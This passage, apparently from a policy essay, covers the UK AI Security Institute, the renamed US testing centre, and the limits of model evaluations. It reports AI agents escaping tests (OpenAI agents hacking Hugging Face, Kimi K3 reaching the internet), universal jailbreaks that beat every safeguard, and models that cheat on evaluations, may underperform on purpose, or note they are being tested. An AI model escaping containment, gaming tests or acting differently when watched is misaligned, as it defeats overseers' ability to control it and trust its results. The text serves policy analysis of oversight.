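Research on the more speculative dangers grew after February 2025, so the turn to "security" did not push them out. The research agenda the institute published that spring included loss of control alongside weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute also had teams for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and for control, which means limiting the damage a system could do if that attempt fails.

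In April 2025 the institute published tests for self-replication, which measure whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, for instance by renting a server or passing an identity check. A system that can do this would be harder to switch off. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that began with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. By comparison, it had announced £8.5 million in 2024 for research on protecting society from AI, including from deepfakes.

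The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 summarised two years of testing. The best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025, though its researchers thought models were still unlikely to replicate themselves outside the laboratory. According to Computer Weekly's summary, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks around half the time, up from less than 10 percent two years earlier. The magazine also reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

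The same publication had a chapter on people who rely on chatbots for emotional support, which has little to do with national security. So the institute's work remained somewhat broader than its new name, much as the operative goals of Perrow's hospital differed from its official ones. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, an April answer to a parliamentary question, that the institute had tested more than 30 models.

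Private companies funded some of this growth. Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic were among the Alignment Project's first partners, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million. The companies had reason to want alignment research, because an AI system that ignores its instructions is dangerous and bad for business. But the institute now depended on some of the same firms for both money and access to their models. Alignment research is easier to expand because the industry likes it, so its growth does not show that the institute would be equally free to study, say, whether a company should stop training a model.

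### Access by permission

The institute has never had a legal right to examine an AI model. At Bletchley the leading companies agreed that governments could test new models before release, but the agreement was voluntary and each company decided what it meant. Within six months, Politico reported that some developers had not given the institute their models to test before release. According to Computer Weekly, these reports worried the Commons science committee in 2024.

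The Labour government promised to fix this. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that ministers agreed AI needed its own legislation. They planned binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and wanted to put the institute on a statutory footing. They had still not done so by November 2026, when *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The second was the lack of legal powers over access. The MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation also did not guarantee that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act when the institute and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

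For most of its history the arrangement worked better than this might suggest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-release tests, and note that ten other countries have set up similar organisations. Companies also benefited, since the government paid skilled people to look for flaws in their products.

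The weakness became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without giving it to the institute first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that the institute had never before been left out of Anthropic's pre-release tests. The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first "because they're American companies".

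On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) calls this a softer stance on international safety work, and notes that two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which the institute already could not access by 9 September, at least 32 days before the reversal.

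The episode fits poorly with some critics' view that an institution can protect itself by narrowing its subject. Nineteen months earlier, the institute had dropped the topics that Washington disliked and put "security" in its name, but it still lost access, for a reason unrelated to anything it had studied. Its new emphasis may even have made things slightly worse, because once officials on both sides of the Atlantic describe a model mainly as a security matter, it is natural for one government to treat the model as a national asset and keep it at home for a while.

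A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament could require companies to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain, but that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling there. An American company that receives contradictory instructions from London and Washington will also probably obey Washington. The MPs acknowledge that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A legal power would help more in ordinary disputes, when a company finds testing inconvenient. It would also let the institute criticise a company without worrying about whether it would be invited back.

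The institute can test open models without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download them. Kyle's instruction to test models "wherever they come from" therefore reduced its dependence on developers a little, but the most capable models are closed.

Companies can also control what outsiders learn after giving them access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. People also move between government and the companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, was taking up a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety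 and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Onwurah to the AI minister, objected to this arrangement, which Onwurah called a clear conflict of interest. None of this proves that the companies have influenced the institute's findings, but Selznick found informal co-optation in this kind of relationship at the TVA.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the dispute that the institute can no longer count on privileged access to models, and suggest that it develop other lines of work. It could help British testing firms grow, set requirements for government purchases of testing services, and study how to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. The first two would go beyond its present remit, and both writers acknowledge that ministers would have to widen it. This is good advice for keeping an organisation useful, and research on verification could matter a lot if governments ever agree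 on limits. But supporting a domestic industry is very different from preventing loss of control. If the institute moved mainly into supporting industry after losing access to models, that would be a clear case of goal displacement, even though it would also be returning to something like the taskforce's original purpose.

### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page letter (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026) to Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Downing Street published it the next day. The directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were unsure how far it would go, but one possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI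 without human involvement. They stressed that they were uncertain, but believed that if nothing changed, AI's capabilities might grow "faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

They also wrote that existing safety techniques had significant limitations. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgement that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Their judgement is close to the fear Sunak described in 2023 as extreme and unlikely, and it came from civil servants running an institute that had supposedly turned to security work.

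Part of their evidence came from the institute's own measurements. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. If a model can now complete a task that takes a skilled person one hour, in two years it would reach tasks of eight hours at the old rate (three doublings), or about 28 hours if the length doubled every five months (4.8 doublings).

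These figures support one half of the directors' claim better than the other, because they show capabilities growing quickly in one field but not how quickly oversight is improving. For evidence on oversight, the institute could draw on its work on safeguards, which had improved but still always failed in the end. The evidence on AI building AI is harder for outsiders to judge because most of it is inside the companies. The institute tests models shortly before release, when a company may already have been using the model in its own research for months.

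The institute had publicly acknowledged this problem before the letter. On 12 October, the day after news that its access would be restored, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper said that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". It also said that requirements for developers were not something it sought to mandate, and the institute had been reluctant to ask for powers since 2023. The letter gave the prime minister a stronger version of the paper's warning about risk.

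### What Burnham did with it

On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other Commons committees. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript. The prime minister called the moment a "line in the sand" and said that humans had to remain in control of the technology. He proposed four principles to start an international conversation: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts who might work inside the laboratories, and maximising the benefits of AI. He did not propose a ban on superintelligence, which some campaigners want. He hoped for an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but thought the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November to act.

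News reports made the institute sound slightly more alarmed than the transcript does. The Straits Times attributed to the letter the view that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations. The phrase "dangerous tipping point" was also his. The directors' statement was more cautious and acknowledged high uncertainty.

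Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a technical body can keep a catastrophic issue alive. Burnham thanked Sunak for setting up the institute and called it "a global asset". He could have relied on the companies for the same message. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing, and he told MPs that people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene. But when a prime minister repeats an AI company's warning, people may suspect that the company is advertising its product or trying to burden its competitors. The institute was less open to that suspicion because it had measured the trend itself and had nothing to sell.

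The institute's reputation for technical work probably mattered here. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that in September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would threaten the human species within ten years at more than 10 percent. Asked about AI in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". The directors made a far more modest claim and gave no probability of extinction, but Burnham responded with a set of principles for the G20 and a public statement on which he had taken "considerable advice".

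### Why the warning came when it did

However, besides the institute's research, most other events between July and November made a warning easier to give. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and Amodei called for governments to "pace the frontier". On 13 October the business committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then from four of the leading AI companies, and then from the institute (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In the last week of November a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI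 had assisted the attack, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

By then the institute's sponsors wanted to hear about the danger. Burnham had announced in September that AI would top Britain's G20 agenda. The American government had relented over access, and its position on safety rules seemed to be shifting. At least some of the companies were asking for guardrails. De Zoete and Burnikell took hardly any risk with the man they were writing to. They took a small one with the White House, which had shown it could cut them off and might do so again.

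There are also hints that the institute did not push itself forward when the political mood was less clear. Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to de Zoete on 7 September that MPs had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting they had requested in July. Officials eager to alert Parliament do not usually take this long to reply, but the summer recess may explain some of the delay, and civil servants normally need a minister's approval before they speak to a committee.

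So the letter only partly supports the case for standing bodies. The directors reported new facts plainly, but they did so when it was fairly safe. NASA's warning about 2024 YR4 was also fairly safe to give, whereas UNEP has repeatedly told the governments that fund it that they are failing. The institute would face a harder test if, in a year when ministers were hoping for a new data centre, it found that a popular model from a friendly company was too dangerous to release.

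Outside events only partly explain the warning, though. The cyberattacks made AI urgent, but on their own they were a reason to improve the defences of government computers. Hackers have attacked ministries for decades, and a prime minister could not infer from an attack on a pensions department that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. The institute made that connection. It could do so because it had kept people working on loss of control through two changes of government and a change of name, at times when few ministers were asking about it. Events probably determined when the warning came and how widely it was heard, while the institute's research shaped its content.

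The letter also fits the critics' theory badly because they expect an institution to drop the catastrophe and keep the manageable problems, and ministers did roughly the reverse. They dropped bias, a present and measurable harm, and kept the possibility that people might lose control of AI. The institute still has no power to act on its own warnings. The MPs' report of 18 November recommended legal rights of access and a power to stop dangerous releases. Burnham's principle of independent verification is consistent with those recommendations, but it does not oblige any company to give the institute access.

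## The United States AI testing centre and its three names

Britain's institute warned the prime minister, and then the public, that AI might outgrow human control. Its American counterpart would find it harder to give such a warning. The office belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Department of Commerce, and has had three names in three years. Between April and July 2026 it lost two directors, and in June the White House reportedly ordered it to stop publishing its test results. The office was losing influence during those months, while the federal government became much more involved in deciding when companies could release new models.

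### From "safety" to "demonstrable risks"

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, a day before Sunak launched the British one. President Biden had just signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), which required NIST to write guidelines for testing and developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The institute had a broad job. It would help write standards for safety and security, look for ways to identify AI-generated content, and study both new risks and harms that AI was already causing.

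Biden's order also defined the models that most worried the government as those that could make it much easier for a non-expert to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. Loss of control was therefore an official American concern from the start. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, covering biology, hacking, and the ability to write software and develop AI.

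President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute's director left in February, and journalists warned that job cuts at NIST would fall heavily on the institute's staff. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had long used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. According to the department's announcement, as reported by SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks".

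By October 2026 the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's mission statement for it is nearly word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, 2025 | CAISSI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Standards and tests for safe AI | Voluntary testing and standards, as industry's main contact in government | Unchanged |
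| Risks named | New risks and existing harms (Biden's order named weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the AI systems of adversaries | Unchanged |
| Reporting line | NIST, in the Commerce Department | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Formally unchanged, but informally to the White House as well |

The most important word added to the centre's mission in 2025 was "demonstrable". Testers can demonstrate that a model is good at hacking by letting it attack a closed network, but they cannot demonstrate that some future model will escape human control. On a strict reading, the centre could not work on that danger, but British ministers kept it on their own institute's list when they renamed the institute.

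The centre doesn't seem to have read the word so strictly. The statement introduces its three examples with "such as", which leaves room for others. NIST lists a recent publication by the centre on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of models. Some of the worst accidents of 2026 happened at those stages, including the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July, so part of what people meant by loss of control had by then become demonstrable.

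Critics who think that institutions narrow their work to survive have a better example here than in Britain, because the institute retreated from subjects the new administration disliked a few months after its staff were threatened. However, Lutnick announced the change, and there is no sign that the institute's officials proposed it to save their jobs. Trump's appointees disliked the old mission and had the power to replace it. If the staff did hope that a narrower mission would protect them, they were disappointed in 2026.

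### Two directors and an executive order

In April 2026 the AI researcher Collin Burns became head of the centre, but he lost the job after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and many people suspected that he lost the job because the administration was hostile to the company. Chris Fall replaced him.

That month Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce Department official quoted by the news site The Information. The two were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the account.

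On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its view of AI as both a strategic asset and "an emerging attack vector". Much of the order concerns the defence of government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers who use AI. The third section deals with new models and sets up a process with these steps:

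1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
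5. The developer and the government together choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

Every step is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it is not intended to create a licence. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had asked for more, setting 90 days of early access.

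The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the process. The list of those the NSA's director should consult about which models to cover includes Kratsios and Cairncross but not the Commerce Department. The president gave the lead to other agencies even though CAISI had two and a half years' experience of testing AI models.

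The process is also narrower than the centre's mission, because it measures only cyber capabilities. A model that gives excellent advice on growing dangerous viruses but is mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below the NSA's threshold, even though CAISI's mission covers it. This gap may be small, since the most capable general models tend to be good at both. It would matter more for a specialised biological model, which might be unable to hack at all.

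### The halt to publication

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. According to later accounts, officials had told it to stop publishing its findings about advanced models. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios to ask the White House to reconsider (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He sent Lutnick only a copy, which suggests he thought Cairncross and Kratsios were in charge.

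Budd supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together. The argument for publication was that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones. In its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, testers used a common jailbreak, and DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. That finding could help an American business considering DeepSeek because it was cheap.

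Fall resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre for the time being. NIST kept expanding its testing elsewhere, and a week later it launched a separate programme to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to ask why the centre had been unable to keep a director and why the administration had blocked its reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His letter describes Fall's departure as a resignation in one place and as an abrupt removal by the White House in another, and it is still not much clearer which it was. Khanna also complained that the centre's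 latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the centre to study both and publish the results as appropriate.

The halt was only partial. In late July the centre and Britain's institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST also lists an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August. Another entry is a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much better people become at a dangerous task with AI's help. The guide carries the centre's newest name and is open for comment until February 2027. It explains how to test a model but doesn't report results for any model.

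These exceptions suggest that the centre could still publish methods and findings about foreign models. If the main gap is results for American models, readers would learn about weaknesses in Kimi and GLM but would have to rely on what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their own models, which are more capable and have far more American users.

Budd wrote about American leadership. Khanna wrote mostly about Chinese propaganda and cyberattacks, though he mentioned that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test onto the open internet in August. Neither presented AI as a possible catastrophe. Even the legislators who wanted the centre's work made public treated the subject largely as competition with China.

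### What secrecy changes

Secret test results can still protect people. If the NSA finds that a new model can break into hospital systems, officials can warn the hospitals, help them fix the flaw, and ask the company to delay the release, all without a public report. The June order created a clearinghouse for this kind of work.

Publication lets outsiders check the testers' work. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. Other researchers can spot such a mistake only if they can read how the test worked. They can also repeat the test if anyone can download the model, as is the case with DeepSeek's. Officials who read a classified summary usually cannot spot these mistakes or repeat the test.

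Published results also give people outside the government evidence they can quote. Khanna quoted the joint test of Kimi K3 when he asked Lutnick how the department would deal with models like it. He could not have quoted a classified finding about an American model, even if somebody had briefed him on it. In the 1960s, secret data similarly gave nuclear strategists an advantage over their critics.

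There is a reasonable security case for withholding some results. If the centre reported that a model can find flaws in a certain type of industrial controller, attackers would learn which model to use and which equipment to target, possibly months before operators could repair it. Developers can use detailed descriptions of tests to train models to pass them. The NSA also knows things about real attacks that would improve a test but that it cannot reveal. Companies may show government testers more if they expect confidentiality.

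However, these arguments mostly support delaying and editing publication. Security researchers who discover a software flaw commonly give the manufacturer about 90 days to fix it before they publish, and can leave out the instructions for exploiting it. Britain's institute reports trends across many models without revealing its tests. The assessment of Kimi K3 disclosed a serious weakness in the model's safeguards without explaining how to carry out an attack. Budd asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which would leave plenty of room for the NSA's concerns. It is hard to see a security reason for withholding findings about Chinese censorship.

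### Closer to the president

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press gave a fuller account, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre still had no permanent head, and its budget was 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

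Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that such institutions should rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The report compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Trump had asked AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

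Others thought that working closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the president can delay a model's release or find money for more testers, while NIST is far removed from most such decisions. If a test shows something alarming, it helps to have somebody in the White House who can explain it. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so not all of the industry wanted it to stay weak.

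So far the centre has not received more money. Seven months after Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run it, it was still tiny and leaderless. Moving three senior people out of such a small organisation could also reduce its expertise, however useful they are in their new jobs.

The centre has lost some of its mission, its freedom to publish and its independence at different times, and each loss creates a different risk. After the mission narrowed in 2025, the centre might not look for certain problems. Since the restrictions on publishing in June 2026, the testers might find a problem and the public might not hear of it. As the centre becomes less independent, officials could influence what the testers look for or how they describe their findings.

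The last two losses make each other worse. A politically controlled office that publishes its methods and data can't easily distort a result, because other researchers will notice. People can also have some confidence in secret work if the testers don't report to anyone who wants a particular result. Since April the centre has lost much of both protections. There is no evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would now have difficulty discovering it if someone had.

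### More power over releases

Meanwhile, the government was using more power over AI models than ever before. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal website Lawfare, argues that this is in practice a licensing system. By September the White House was also influencing which foreign governments could test American models.

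The federal government therefore remained interested in dangerous AI even as it sidelined the centre. It concentrated on cyberattacks and acted more forcefully than the Biden administration had, at least towards individual companies. Somebody who worries about catastrophe might prefer this to a well-funded institute that publishes excellent reports but cannot stop anything. A government that can withdraw a model because it is too good at hacking could also withdraw one that helps people make biological weapons.

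But greater power makes the secrecy more troubling. The public can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous, because they had a quarrel with its developer, or because they wanted to give the United States an advantage. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework the June order called for. If the government lets a dangerous model through, outsiders won't know what its testers found.

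### "Super intelligence" as an official term

The centre's latest name comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

Before this, "superintelligence" usually meant a machine that outthinks the best human minds in nearly every field, and the word was prominent in warnings. Jason Blazakis, in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building such a machine before anyone knows how to control it could kill everyone. Hundreds of researchers and technology leaders, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. So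 the government may have taken a frightening word from the critics and used it to advertise the technology.

The text of the order supports this description of its tone. In its policy paragraph, quoted in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026), the new term is supposed to reflect AI's "transformative capabilities" and "limitless opportunities". The paragraph doesn't mention any danger. The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, announces a race for super intelligence and adds "We intend to win it."

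It is much less likely that Trump chose the term to disarm his critics. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in, and the timing fits. But Trump had been complaining about the word "artificial" since July 2025, when he called the technology "pure genius". He considered "supreme", "superior" and "extreme" before telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he had settled on "super". If he had wanted to take the word "superintelligence" from Yudkowsky, he would hardly have considered three others first. Technology companies were also already promising superintelligence, and Meta named a research division after it in 2025.

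This is also not co-optation in Selznick's sense, which requires an organisation to bring in people who threaten it. The campaigners who had used "super intelligence" as a warning had no say in any decision. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Trump posted pages under the order's title with his own signature and those of six technology leaders, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei.

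The renaming could still make their warnings harder to express. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the new term covers whatever federal law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That includes spam filters, so in official language a call to ban superintelligence covers them too. A warning that superintelligence may arrive within a few years makes no sense in that language, because the government has used systems that meet the definition for decades.

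This effect is limited for now. The order applies to the executive branch's own documents and does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts. The day after Trump signed it, NIST retitled an old web page about AI, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still links to the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. Journalists and members of Congress can call the technology what they like, although Trump has described people who reject the new term as "THE ENEMY!"

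Some people have taken the new word literally. On 2 November the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, renamed its AI policy programme. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond uses "super intelligence" to mean persistent, goal-directed agents, as distinct from chess engines and spam filters. He writes that these agents exceed human experts in several respects and may soon surpass people in every kind of thinking, a prospect he calls an urgent question of national readiness. Officials could once have dismissed such talk as science fiction, but their own government now uses the term officially.

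The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence to Congress. If the law set a threshold, such as outperforming experts in most fields, officials would have to decide whether a particular model had reached it, and the testing centre would be an obvious place to test the model. Kratsios may prefer a less demanding definition. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, he used the new term while arguing against international bodies that might constrain innovation.

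## What AI model tests measure and what they leave out

Testers who had to apply a legal definition of super intelligence would face difficulties that have little to do with their sponsors, because nobody knows how to measure the danger of an AI model directly. Instead they run a model evaluation, which usually has six steps:

1. Choose a threat, such as an AI system that breaks into computer networks without human help.
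2. Design tasks that stand for the threat but are safe to run in a laboratory.
3. Run the model on the tasks inside a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools, see what happened and try again.
4. Score the results.
5. Compare the score with a threshold, preferably one that the testers set beforehand.
6. Infer how much risk the model poses outside the laboratory.

Scoring a model on a test is often easy. Most disputes are about whether the tasks represent the threat and how much anyone can infer from the score.

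### The length of a cyber task

In the spring of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which explains how AISI measures the length of cyber task that a model can complete alone. In each task, the model has to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained targets. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

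AISI then runs each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI says this result holds only in its set-up, with that token limit, and for tasks similar to the ones it used.

The 80 percent is a convention, and it matters a good deal. Suppose a model's success rate falls with task length as follows (the figures are invented):

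| Time a human expert needs | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 40 minutes | 64% |
| 80 minutes | 50% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 23% |

One newspaper could truthfully report that this model handles 16-minute tasks and another that it handles 80-minute tasks. A hospital worried about thousands of automated attacks should probably look at the bottom row, since an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

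AISI estimates the speed of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. This produced the doubling time of 4.7 months that later worried the institute's directors. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tests of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The two organisations used different tasks, so the agreement is fairly reassuring.

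AISI did not compare the result with a threshold. It says its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular level of capability, or how well a model would do against a real system with defenders. It also runs models on two simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges", to get closer to a real attack. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. But the model started with access to the networks, and nobody was defending them. The version AISI tested before release did less well, so a test of an early version can understate what the finished product can do.

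### What the score can't rule out

The longest task in AISI's main set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. These results are strong evidence that both models can do tasks like these, but they don't show the upper limit of the models' ability.

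Six tasks is also a small sample. A model that can solve only 61 percent of all tasks of this length would still solve all six about one time in twenty if AISI had picked them at random (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length, so it keeps a limit that it knows is low. On the cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times that limit, and expects that even more would help. The limit keeps the measure comparable from year to year, but it also means AISI tests the models under a restriction that no serious attacker would accept.

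A success is usually more informative than a failure. If a model breaks into a test machine, it can break into that kind of machine, but a failure may only mean that it refused or that the testers set it up badly. Testers call getting a model to do its best "elicitation", and they can never be sure they have finished. So a developer who wants to show that a model *cannot* help build a weapon needs tests so much easier than the real task that a model that fails them could not help with the real task either. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such tests are becoming scarce. Replacing them is expensive, because having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

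Even a success can mislead if the model cheated, for example by finding the answer file, and a model might also fail on purpose. METR checked for both before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and prepared the model gave METR more confidence. This approach was sensible, but it works only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing and the company's answers are accurate. METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

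Tests of behaviour are more fragile than tests of ability. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the 16-minute score, sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves well in such a test may behave well everywhere, or only when it detects a test. AISI's cyber score doesn't show which, because the testers instruct the model to attack. The score is therefore little evidence about loss of control, where the worry is what a system does without being asked.

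### Tests wear out

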